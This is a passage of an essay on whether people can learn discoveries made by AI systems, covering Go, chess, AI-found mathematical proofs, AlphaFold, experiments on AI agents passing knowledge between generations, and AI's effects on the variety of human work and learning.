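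Of the 600 people in the human-only populations, one found the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In 9 of the 15 mixed populations, people used the strategy in every later generation, up to three generations after anyone had watched a machine. In the other six, people learned it from the machines but then lost it. About 90 per cent of the first learners chose a machine as their teacher, and by the last generation every player's chain of teachers led back to a machine.

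The benefit shrank as people passed the strategy on. Players who learned directly from the first generation scored about 405 points more in the mixed populations than in the human-only ones, but by the last generation the difference was 229. Both estimates are rough, but Henrich's model predicts such losses when copying is imperfect. Five generations are too few to show whether the decline would have stopped.

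Brinkmann and colleagues also asked players to describe their strategy in writing, but did not show the descriptions to the next generation. In the mixed populations, 30 to 50 per cent of players in each generation wrote that they accepted losses on purpose. The players gained more understanding than the students in the wheel experiment, although at least half did not state this central idea.

### Three conditions

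According to Brinkmann and colleagues, a machine's discovery has a lasting effect on human culture only if it meets three conditions. It must be hard for people to find on their own, since otherwise they wouldn't need the machine. People must be able to learn it and teach it to others. It must also be visibly better than what they already do.

A computer simulation varied these conditions. Simulated players could use a random, a greedy or an optimal strategy, and machines were a thousand times as likely as people to discover the optimal one. If a person who tries something new has a one in 10,000 chance of finding it, then under the simulation's settings a human-only population finds it in about 0.6 per cent of cases over all five generations. Three machines find it in about 60 per cent of cases in the first generation alone. The outcome after that depends on how often attempts to copy succeed,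 which the simulation varied from 70 to 100 per cent.

The machines made a lasting difference only when the strategy was hard to find and not too hard to copy. They made no lasting difference when players chose their teachers at random instead of picking the highest scorer. This could be a serious limit outside the laboratory, where nobody displays the scores. If an AI system recommends a crop rotation that pays off after eight years, neighbours have no reason to copy the first farmer who tries it until the eighth harvest, and by then the weather may have hidden the benefit.

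Brinkmann and colleagues also had to adjust the game after pilot versions in which people either found the best strategy without help or could not learn it because it required a long, exact sequence of moves. The experiment shows that people can keep a machine's discovery. However, its nine successes in fifteen cannot be used to estimate how many real discoveries people could learn but not find on their own.

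### Go after AlphaGo

The board game Go offers a much larger test, because professionals have recorded their games for centuries and we know when machines overtook them. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol. Its now-famous move 37 in the second game astonished Lee and the commentators.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, used a later program, KataGo, to judge 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Players also began to depart from previously recorded sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, the moves that did so scored on average 0.61 points lower on the index of quality than familiar moves. Afterwards, the gap shrank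 to 0.09 points.

Players might simply have memorised the machine's moves, so Shin and colleagues looked for improvement where memory could not help:

- About 60 per cent of human moves differed from the one KataGo preferred, and these moves improved too.
- By move 21, 99 per cent of games had reached a position that no earlier game in the records had followed, yet moves 21 to 50 also improved.
- Players chose better replies even just after an opponent had departed from the machine's preferred line.

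A before-and-after comparison can't exclude every other cause, but it would be a strange coincidence if professionals had improved just then for an unrelated reason. They evidently learned something general from the programs, though it is less clear that they could explain what they had learned. In Graham's *AI is rewiring how the world’s best Go players think*, the Go professor Nam Chi-hyung says top players have not yet worked out the principles behind AI's moves, and a player describes learning from AI as developing "a gut feeling".

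Players also became more alike in the corner patterns they chose. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, counted how often players used each standard corner pattern (the first eight alternating moves in a corner) in nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. For years the four most popular patterns made up 8 to 13 per cent of the total. After the first strong public program came out in February 2017, their share rose to as much as 37 per cent. One pattern that professionals had almost never played reached 18.7 per cent. By a standard measure of concentration, the variety fell from the equivalent of about 200 equally popular patterns to about 20.

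The best players changed most. In 2021 the top tenth of professionals chose one of the ten most popular patterns 66.8 per cent of the time, compared with 52.6 per cent for the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues think this is because the programs did not explain their moves, so only very skilled players could see what made a pattern good and how to continue from it. That is plausible, but players can use a pattern without understanding it, and top players may also spend more time with the programs. In either case, weaker players can copy stronger ones, as the later generations did in Brinkmann and colleagues' game.

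The loss of variety began before AI. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, examined 118,348 games played between 1600 and 2024 and found that the variety of first and second moves had been falling since the 1980s. It was lowest in 2012, four years before AlphaGo's victory, and then rose slightly when the programs arrived. Beheim links the decline to a change from many small communities of players to a few large ones, which fits the experiments in which partly separate groups preserved more ideas. The two studies are compatible because a player can choose an old opening and still play the corner pattern that programs favour.

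Beheim's other finding may explain why Go players could learn so much. Later programs taught themselves without human games, yet they settled on the same main families of openings people had developed over centuries. Professionals in 2016 therefore had to learn refinements to a game they already knew. Beheim suggests that the same play would have been totally alien to players of the feudal era, who lacked three centuries of other people's discoveries. People can learn more from a machine when their culture has already built up a lot of knowledge about the subject, which supports the cultural reply.

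### Teaching grandmasters

AlphaZero, a relative of AlphaGo that taught itself chess without seeing any human games, also rediscovered much of what people knew. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be found in its network. But not everything a strong program learns has a human equivalent. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, examined a different chess network, one of grandmaster strength. Its early layers represented human ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but its deeper layers, which matter more for its strength, did so with only 50 to 65 per cent accuracy.

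Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract ideas that AlphaZero had and people lacked. Their method had four steps:

1. They compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred in a position with worse lines it had considered, and looked for a simple pattern in the network's internal numbers that was stronger in the preferred line. They treated each such pattern as a candidate concept.
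2. They gave an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero examples of each concept, and kept the concept only if this version then did better in new positions of the same kind. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
3. They removed a further 27.1 per cent of the rest because AlphaZero's games did not express them better than human games did.
4. They turned the surviving concepts into chess puzzles.

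Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried some of the puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying the solutions | Correct on new puzzles afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
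| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 per cent to 47 per cent. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further, to provoke a pawn move that weakened the enemy king, and then brought it back to the same square. Because of that small weakness, AlphaZero could later give up its queen for a knight and a bishop, which chess teachers normally warn against.

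Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. It had four participants and no comparison group that practised on unrelated puzzles, so the grandmasters may have learned only to look for stranger moves. The study also doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because it used only teaching material that had already passed a test of teachability. Some discarded candidates were probably familiar ideas or applied to only one position, but others may have been good ideas that are very hard to teach.

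The grandmasters learned from examples alone because the method does not put concepts into words. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) suggests that learning will become easier now that models can explain their reasoning in English. These explanations would help a great deal if they gave the real reason for a move, but a fluent explanation that leaves out the decisive point could make students more confident without improving their play.

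### A counterexample and a proof

In mathematics, unlike in Go, people can be certain that a result is true long before anybody understands it. Two discoveries from 2026 show that some results can be much harder to learn than others.

The first concerns the Jacobian conjecture, which is about maps that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length by adding and multiplying. If a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is never zero, one can work back from the output to the input within any small region. The conjecture was that if this quantity is also the same everywhere, one can always work back. A spiral staircase shows how working back can be possible within any small region but not overall. Neighbouring steps have different positions on the floor plan, but steps one full turn apart share a position, so you cannot tell from the plan which of them you are standing on.

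On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a map with three inputs that disproves the Jacobian conjecture, and credited the AI model Claude Fable with work that led to it. To check the map, a mathematician only has to confirm that the determinant is constant and that two different inputs give the same output. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports an independent computer check dated the same day. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, published on 21 July 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the map is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would be very unlikely to find it.

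People do not fully understand even this counterexample. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, show that some simple properties explain which combinations of variables appear in the map, but not why those combinations have their particular coefficients. Someone can therefore verify the counterexample in an afternoon without knowing how to find another.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude also found, is much harder to absorb. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks it may be mathematics' version of move 37, although that move was a single stone and players could see the whole position around it. The proof came as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, without a paper for people to read. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof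 of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a written version runs to about 60,000 pages and that Alpöge's first figure, over 250,000, was a joke.

People can know that the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis is correct without understanding it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a check of all 175,187 files, in which two independently written checking programs found no errors. But the mathematician Kevin Buzzard says in McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026) that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

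Five days after the announcement, a much shorter version of about 76,000 lines appeared in lsernau's *grh-lean*, and Rubinstein's checks confirmed it too. Someone who read 500 lines a day would need 93 years for the original and five months for the short version. In Henrich's terms, this should make the proof easier to copy from one mind to another. But a short formal proof can still be very hard to follow, just as a compressed file is smaller than the original but less readable.

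Mathematicians already have an outline. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components and summarises it in three stages. The first uses number theory to limit how large certain sums over prime numbers can become. The second uses analysis to show that the sums would exceed this limit if the zeta function, which encodes the primes, were zero at a point to the right of a particular line. The third uses a symmetry of the function to exclude points to the left of the line, which leaves only the line, as Riemann conjectured. The last two stages are well understood, and nearly all the difficulty is in the first.

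Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems. The guide grew from 164 to 265 pages in a day, but it still reduces the hard part to thirteen statements that it does not prove outright. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that AI has not really produced a proof, because a proof has to be something people can share and learn from. Redefining the word doesn't change the fact that the Riemann hypothesis is proved. But their argument explains why so many mathematicians are dissatisfied with a result they accept.

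The slide presentation *Lean* is more hopeful. It notes that people already rely on mathematics too large for one person to grasp, such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages. It adds that AI can explain formal proofs in ordinary language. This is the division of labour we would expect if the cultural reply is right. But each part of the classification was written by at least one mathematician who understood it, while the hard part of the Riemann proof did not originate with a person who understood it.

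A huge formal proof does little harm to understanding when people already have a readable one, as they did for Fermat's Last Theorem. People had understood its proof since the 1990s, and dozens of Claude agents later translated it into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that the mathematician with a five-year grant for the same task thought we learned nothing about mathematics from the result.

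The number of results is a further problem. Torres notes that OpenAI released 377 in October, most of them from a single prompt. If each took a mathematician a month to digest, they would take one person about 31 years, or 31 people about a year. Tao has argued that mathematicians should put less weight on being first to prove something and more on explaining results and finding each one's "right proof rather than its first proof". His proposal is meant to help mathematical culture absorb more without requiring anyone to become cleverer.

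### Using a discovery without learning it

AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. The shape largely determines what the protein does in the body, so biologists use the predictions to plan experiments and look for drugs. AlphaFold has not given biologists a new intuition for how proteins fold, whereas AlphaGo gave Go players a new intuition for corners. Brinkmann and colleagues classify AlphaFold as a discovery that people can't learn or preserve, although they allow that this could change.

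If AlphaFold disappeared, biologists would keep the protein shapes it has already predicted, but they would have to go back to slow laboratory measurements or older software for new proteins. Go is probably different because a player can practise a new pattern until it feels natural, whereas a protein's shape depends on too many small forces acting at once for anyone to hold in mind. But we can't be sure that Go players would keep everything they have learned. According to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*, professionals train with AI programs every day, so no study of Go has taken the machine away as Brinkmann and colleagues did.

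The Riemann proof is currently more like AlphaFold than Go, but mathematicians can still use the theorem. In 1976, for example, the computer scientist Gary Miller described a fast test for prime numbers that was certain to be right if a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis held. People can rely on the test if they know that the generalised hypothesis is true, even if they don't understand why. Mathematicians who want to adapt the proof's method to another problem need that understanding, and for now they may have to ask an AI system to adapt it.

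People can learn what a machine discovers when someone can condense it into a strategy, pattern or argument that they can practise and test. Learning is easier if they already know the subject well and soon find out whether they have got it right. When the discovery consists of millions of small steps or interactions, people can mostly only rely on it, at least until someone finds a simpler explanation.

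Relying on a result is fairly safe when people can check it independently. Laboratories can measure a sample of the protein structures AlphaFold predicts, and small programs can check a proof line by line. The cultural reply is weakest where people can neither learn how a machine reached its answer nor easily check the answer. If an AI system recommends a pension reform for reasons no economist can follow, the government may not find out whether the advice was good until people have retired under the new rules.

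## Can AI systems build a cumulative culture of their own?

Other machines may be able to learn what one machine has discovered even when people cannot. Knowledge could then build up from one AI system to the next, while people used the results without learning or passing on the knowledge behind them.

The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted something like this in *Mind Children* (1988), an early form of the capture reply. He agreed that humans now owe more to culture than to genes, but expected machines to take over that culture and pass it directly from one generation of machines to the next. He compared human biology to the clay in a theory of the origin of life. In that theory, clay crystals were the first things to reproduce, and some reproduced better with the help of carbon-based molecules, until the molecules could copy themselves and no longer needed the clay. Moravec did not find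 the prospect sad, because he thought of the machines as humanity's children.

### Levy's argument

In 2016 Levy started from much the same view of culture and reached a more comforting conclusion:

1. Humans owe their success to cumulative culture more than to raw intelligence.
2. An AI with intelligence but no culture may therefore be less formidable than people fear.
3. Nothing prevents AI systems from acquiring culture, and they might then improve it faster than people can.
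4. Groups think better when their members disagree, so these systems would have a reason to let humans flourish as a source of different views.

Levy supports the claim about human success with the stories of Franklin and of Burke and Wills. He adds that people have become far more capable over the last 50,000 years or so, although their intelligence has probably changed much less since our species appeared. He calls the rival view the Martian model, after a film about an astronaut who survives alone on Mars by scientific ingenuity. (The astronaut is a trained botanist, so he too relies largely on what other people worked out.)

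The claim that an AI without culture would be weak is harder to support. Levy points out that people may need culture only because individual minds are so limited. A scientist tends to look for evidence that supports her own theory, and science works anyway because her rivals are just as keen to find its flaws. Engineers might build an AI that looks equally hard for evidence for and against a theory, and so needs no rival. Levy answers that every mind has to take some shortcuts, since even choosing a restaurant involves endless possible considerations. He also suspects that a group of stubborn advocates would explore a question more thoroughly than a group of fair-minded reasoners.

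Those are reasons for doubt, but AlphaZero is a counterexample, at least within chess, because it became stronger than any person without learning from human games. The step is more plausible where practice is slow or dangerous. Nobody can test a million vaccination policies overnight, so anyone choosing one has to rely on what others have learned.

### Starting with the library

Companies first train language models to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of human writing, and only afterwards train them to answer questions and carry out tasks. This is nearly the opposite of what was natural to imagine when Levy wrote, which was that engineers would first build an intelligent machine and it would pick up culture later. A new model therefore starts with much of the inheritance that Levy thought an AI might lack, since its training text includes more about medicine than any doctor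 has read and more about law than any judge has read.

Levy considered an AI that had taken in nearly all of human culture from digitised books and newspapers. He thought that without further culture, such an AI could outdo people only if the world stopped changing, since stored solutions go out of date. He thought the world was very unlikely to stop changing, because AI would itself speed up change. This is a good argument about an AI that only stores old knowledge, but AI now also adds new knowledge, at least in mathematics.

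Levy's reservation about practical skill has held up better. He doubts that all know-how can be expressed as statements, and thinks an AI would need a suitable body to acquire the rest. A model can describe how a Netsilik hunter finds a seal's breathing hole, but it has never felt the hole's shape with a piece of antler. It also lacks knowledge that people never write down, such as which supplier a builder has learned not to trust. This gap is large in surgery or plumbing but small in programming, where the written code is most of what a newcomer needs.

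### Cultural technology or new participant?

Some researchers think it is a mistake to ask whether language models will have a culture, because they see models as a technology within human culture. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares them to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. If a tin mine floods, the price of tin rises, and a manufacturer on another continent uses less of it without hearing about the flood. The price condenses what many people know and want into one number. A model similarly summarises more writing than anyone could read. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application draws on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote, and on the judgments of the people who rated the model's answers.

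Farrell and colleagues contrast this with intelligent agents such as people and other animals, which perceive a changing world, revise their beliefs about it and form new goals. Print and markets only transmit and organise what such agents produce, and without new ideas there would be nothing worth transmitting. They argue that large models merely sample and generate text, and that more data and computing power will not turn them into agents, though another kind of AI might become one.

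They are right about where models get most of their knowledge, but the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is evidence against their claim about new ideas. No library contained it, and no printing press has ever given its owner an unknown theorem. *AI as Social Technology* restates the view, arguing that it is a mistake to categorize large models as early versions of agents with motives of their own. That narrower claim may well be true, but a system can add to a culture without having its own motives, just as a hired architect can design a building without wanting it.

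The sociologist James Evans, one of the four original authors, now describes models in both ways. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, still call AI a cultural and social technology, but also call a model "a new actor" that is rewriting culture. They expect this to make culture harder to forecast, because the systems researchers use to measure it now also change it. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, call AI both a generator and a gatekeeper of culture. An image generator can produce hundreds of designs for an avocado-shaped chair in seconds, and a recommendation system then influences which designs people see.

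Even if models were only a technology, humans could still lose their decisive role. Farrell and colleagues note that earlier technologies displaced clerks, typists and people employed as "computers". A market can also override people's wishes without having goals. For example, a fall in the price of coal can close a town's only mine even if everyone who lives there wants it to stay open.

### Learners that people can copy

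Culture among AI systems would work under different conditions from human culture. An AI model can be copied almost perfectly, so its skills last much longer. In Henrich's population model, the harder craft needed about 4,550 people to keep it from declining, but a population of one would be enough if the average copy lost nothing.

Developers can also merge what many copies of a model learn. Suppose a firm runs a thousand copies, and each prepares a different company's tax return. The firm can train the next version on all thousand records, so that every copy of that version benefits from every case. A thousand human accountants would need about 83 hours to each give the others a five-minute talk, and they would forget most of what they heard.

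Training a medical specialist takes a decade or more, whereas an AI model can be copied in minutes. Training the original model takes months, but the company does it only once for all the copies. It can also keep a saved model indefinitely. If the Polar Inuit could have stored a kayak builder's knowledge this way, they would not have lost their kayaks because of the epidemic.

Exact copying has drawbacks too. If the tax model misreads a rule, the same mistake can appear in all thousand returns, and the firm has no colleague who learned the rule from someone else and might catch it. Improvement also requires different attempts to choose between, and identical copies provide few. And companies don't always train a new version on what a model learned at work. Often the model writes a short summary for its successor, which is much closer to how humans pass on knowledge.

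### Generations compared with a single agent

Whether later generations of AI surpass what one agent can achieve alone depends on what they receive from earlier ones. In *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (Cook, Lu and colleagues, 2024), small agents learned by trial and error to memorise sequences, find goals in the right order and plan short routes between cities. In the tests of learning within a task, each new agent could watch the previous generation's best performer, but less often as practice went on, so it had to learn to manage alone. During their initial training, these agents had watched an expert that sometimes made mistakes, which taught them not to copy everything.

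Generations of agents that combined copying with exploration outperformed agents that had the same total experience in one lifetime. This is the clearest sign of accumulation among artificial agents, but the tasks were simple. The researchers also chose the best performer for the next generation to watch, and outside an experiment it can take years to find out who did best.

Language models struggled more in a November 2026 experiment. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small text worlds with hidden rules. In one, an agent had to set two dials to match two lamps and then press buttons in the right order. Nobody told the agent the rules or the goal. Each attempt, or life, earned up to five marks, and the layout changed between lives, so an agent could not succeed by repeating its earlier moves.

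One agent played eight lives and remembered everything. In a chain, eight agents played one life each, and each left its successor a note of at most 300 characters. Agents given a note of this length by the designer nearly always did well, so the limit left enough space for the rules. All six models still learned less in the chain than as a single agent. For four of them, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as the single agent had by its fourth life, and for the other two, it did worse.

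Liu then varied what the agents in the chain received. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on the ten worlds where the chain fell furthest behind.

| What the agent knew about earlier lives | Average marks in lives 5 to 8 |
|---|---|
| A short note, based on the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| A short note, based on the full record of all earlier lives | 3.47 |
| The full record itself | 4.29 |
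| Its own memory of playing every life | 4.24 |

A fresh agent with the full record did as well as one that had experienced all of it, so replacing the agent did not reduce performance. Most of the loss came from writing summaries of summaries. Suppose a lever is dangerous only when a lamp is dim. An agent that dies pulling it may write "avoid the lever", and its successor then never finds out that the lever is safe in bright light. The lamp was the important detail, but the first agent couldn't have known that after one life. In the actual notes, a correct fact carried over to the next note almost nine times out of ten, while a fact missing from one note appeared in the next only about one time in seven. Asking the agents for better notes hardly helped.

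Chains of people did better in the 2021 study by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues that inspired Liu's design. Each person played an unfamiliar video game for two lives and left a message for the next, and the chains learned about as fast as individuals with unlimited lives. The two studies are not quite comparable, because Liu's layouts changed and passing on a route was useless. AI systems also have a remedy that people lack, because a successor can read the whole record in moments. A model can read the record of eight short games at once, but perhaps not that of ten years of a company's work.

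In *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, Zhuang (2025) avoided the problem of notes by letting models store what they learned in their internal settings. Four small models solved mathematical problems separately. A solution entered a shared collection only if all the other models judged it correct, and the models then favoured the clearest solutions. After the collection reached 1,024 solutions, each model trained on them, and the cycle began again.

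The models' average scores rose by 8.8 to 18.9 points, which was 2.9 to 6.5 points more than with the best method of training a model alone. Checking each other's work mattered most. Without it, the average score fell from 54.8 to 37.8, compared with 49.6 without the shared collection. So these models achieved more together than alone, but they only narrowed the gap to much larger models, which is a long way from producing new knowledge.

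### A private shorthand

Culture includes conventions as well as skills, and language models can invent conventions too. In *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026), two agents had to save an alien. One could see its symptoms and treat it, and the other had the list of remedies. Each character in their messages used up a second of the time available.

When time was short and the agents could talk between rounds, they developed codes. One pair wrote "T1 lf gnt 12s" for an instruction to sound a gentle tone near all six faces for 12 seconds, starting from the left. Agents could also combine parts of their code into new messages, and their partners could often work out the meaning.

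After 14 rounds, the researchers replaced one agent with a newcomer that had seen up to ten earlier rounds but none of the discussions in which the pair had agreed on the code. Newcomers did better the more rounds they had seen, and sometimes asked what a term meant. Some codes were much easier to pick up than others. One pair using GPT-5.4 would have succeeded 85 per cent of the time if it had continued unchanged, but succeeded 97 per cent of the time with a newcomer. For one pair using Claude Opus 4.7, the change reduced success from 94 to 55 per cent. The older model Llama 3.3 couldn't invent a code, but could partly learn one from a stronger model.

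Stengel-Eskin and colleagues conclude that current language models have the ingredients of cumulative culture. That limited claim fits their experiment, because they replaced only one agent, once, and Mesoudi and Thornton's definition also requires later learners to keep adding improvements. Still, the agents ended up with messages that most people could not read, even though they had no reason to hide anything. A company that pays for every word its AI systems exchange creates similar pressure to be brief, and its staff may struggle to take part in the resulting culture.

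*TerraLingua* (2026) describes a longer-running simulated society. Its agents had limited lifespans and competed for food, but could leave texts that remained after they died. Later agents built on some of these texts, divided up work and tried to set up forms of government. Outcomes differed between runs, depending on which inventions and forms of organisation appeared. However, another AI system did much of the interpreting. Also, a text that developed through many earlier versions is not necessarily better than the first.

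### Mathematics as a shared record

Mathematics offers evidence from outside the laboratory. Abrishami reports that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4 per cent in April 2026 to 25 per cent in August, when 6 per cent credited AI with a substantial contribution (*In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*). Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, examined 32,944 papers and found that substantive use of AI rose from 1.39 per cent of papers in March to 14.09 per cent in the first 20 days of August. The two August figures presumably differ because the studies use different thresholds for substantial use. By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026).

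Some of the rise may reflect greater openness. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, asks mathematicians to include a section on the tools they used. But AI's abilities have clearly also changed. Etingof and Gerovitch write in *Mathematics of the Future* (2026) that language models can produce a decent result within an hour, with little or no human help. Pagel notes in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026) that people had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems by the start of 2026 and have since announced solutions to two more with AI's help.

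These results become part of a cumulative culture only if somebody builds on them, which has already happened. In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and the mathematician Will Sawin soon sharpened the result. The tradition is therefore mixed at present, with people and AI systems building on each other's work. It could continue without people if AI systems also chose the problems and judged which answers were worth keeping.

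Mathematicians disagree about how to record AI's part in this. Quanta Magazine reports that the Leiden Declaration reserves authorship for humans, OpenAI signs papers as a company, and Anthropic lists Claude as an author. *Quick clarification on authorship* defends the declaration's position as a political statement rather than a consequence of any abstract concept of an author. It also mentions mathematicians who refused to sign the declaration because they would sometimes credit an AI that had produced a valid proof.

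There is a good case for naming humans as authors, because an author has to answer questions and take responsibility for mistakes. But if a mathematician signs a proof that an AI system found and that nobody can explain, readers may think humans still have a role they have lost. A plain statement of who did what would avoid this, whoever is listed as an author. Etingof and Gerovitch would go further and replace the "ownership culture" of mathematics, which emphasizes being first, with one that values understanding and judgement.

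### What human disagreement is worth

Levy's most hopeful claim is that AI systems would want humans around for their different views. He thought using existing diversity might be more efficient than simulating it, but conceded that AI systems might learn to simulate it better. Zhuang's experiment supports this concession, since a mixed group of models improved faster and reached a higher level than groups of similar models, without any people taking part. Farrell and colleagues likewise suggest building "society-like" groups of models that hold different perspectives and debate each other.

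Still, models trained on much the same writing may share blind spots. Jin and colleagues found that mathematicians' reported use of AI was highly concentrated in a few systems, with OpenAI's the most common and Anthropic's next. If a handful of systems do most of the world's thinking, a person who has learned something different could be very valuable to them, even if usually less accurate.

But being useful would not give humans a decisive role. A film studio holds test screenings to learn what ordinary viewers think, but it needs only a few hundred of them, and they do not decide which films it makes. Levy's argument might give AI systems a reason to consult some humans, but it gives them no reason to consult everyone or to let anyone overrule them.

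Levy adds that humans would be more useful if they did not fall too far behind, and hopes they would keep up by adopting the AI systems' innovations, as rival peoples have adopted each other's tools. Go players have already learned from AI systems in this way. An AI system's proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be just as public as a game of Go, but mathematicians who could not follow it would struggle to offer a different view of it.

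## Whether AI weakens the way humans pass on knowledge

A person has to become a mathematician before they can offer AI systems a different view of a proof, and that usually takes about ten years of learning from other mathematicians. If AI disrupts that kind of learning, people could lose knowledge even if AI systems never build a culture of their own.

*Machine Culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) divides cultural change into variation (the supply of different ideas and practices), transmission (how people learn them from others) and selection (why some spread while others die out). Between 1300 and 1600, for example, Europeans got gunpowder from China (variation), began printing books (transmission) and developed a new taste for classical art (selection). The paper argues that AI is changing all three processes at once. Most of the effects it lists were conjectures, and many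 could work in either direction. Researchers have since measured some of them.

### How alike people's work becomes

In Henrich's model, each new round of learners copies the best result, so a group benefits when its members' results vary widely. Several experiments suggest that AI help reduces this variety. In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found that readers rated short stories as more creative when the writers had used ideas from AI, but the stories were also more alike. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes a similar result for brainstorming, as well as three studies in which human essays added about two to eight times as much variety to a collection as GPT-4's essays did.

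However, the essay studies compare people to AI, not people who have AI help to people who don't. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) points out that most research on the variety of AI text has the same gap.

Dong and Yakura (2026) tested two kinds of AI help in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*. They asked 644 people to write metaphors in English for experiences such as sitting through their most boring class. Some wrote alone. Others first saw five metaphors from an AI model, which they could use, change or ignore. A third group wrote their own metaphor, and the AI then suggested ways to explain it. Software compared the meaning of each metaphor with the average of all the others on the same topic. The table shows the average similarity.

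| Writers | No AI | AI suggested metaphors | AI explained the writer's own metaphor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

Metaphors became more alike when AI suggested them, but hardly changed when AI helped only with the explanation. The explanations did drift towards a common style. Non-native speakers normally wrote more varied metaphors than native speakers. With AI suggestions, this difference was too small to detect, but the experiment did not provide conclusive evidence that AI had reduced it.

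A panel of 351 people rated the metaphors without knowing which writers had used AI. On average, AI suggestions made metaphors more fitting and better explained, so writers who want good ratings have a reason to accept the suggestions. The weakest metaphors gained the most in novelty.

Dong and Yakura also asked three AI models to write as each participant, given the person's age, education, native language and other details. Every set of simulated metaphors was less varied than every human set. Metaphors from the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, were about three-quarters as varied as those of people writing alone. Making a model's choices more random increased variety only up to a point, and at the highest setting about one word in seven from one model was gibberish. These results give some support to Levy's claim that AI systems would value human diversity. However, the models were well behind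 the best of late 2026, and the task was to write only a few words.

Nobody has shown that this loss of variety slows science or technology. Go players also became more alike after AlphaGo, and they played better because they converged on stronger moves. If every engineer chooses the same safe bolt, nobody is worse off. Convergence does more harm when there is no known best answer, as in writing a novel or looking for a new theory. AI can also add variety, as AlphaGo did with moves that no professional would have considered.

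Almost all these experiments used AI as an assistant. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) notes that AI can now do much of the creative work itself, and that researchers have rarely tested whether a person's contribution survives the later automated steps. If a novelist supplies an unusual plot and AI systems then draft, edit and shorten the book, the plot may become much less unusual.

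### Learning with AI and without it

AI could improve the way people pass on knowledge, because it can store what they have written and teach it. Brinkmann and colleagues mention language models that help revive dying languages. They also warn that models have little information about languages with few written texts, so such a language could gradually lose its distinctive features if people use AI to edit what they write in it.

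Controlled studies show that AI's effect on learning depends a lot on whether it gives students answers or teaches them. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high school students mathematics problems to practise on. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher in practice than students without one, but 17 per cent lower in a later exam that everyone took without AI. Another version gave hints, prepared with teachers, instead of answers. It raised practice scores by 127 per cent but had no measurable effect on exam scores.

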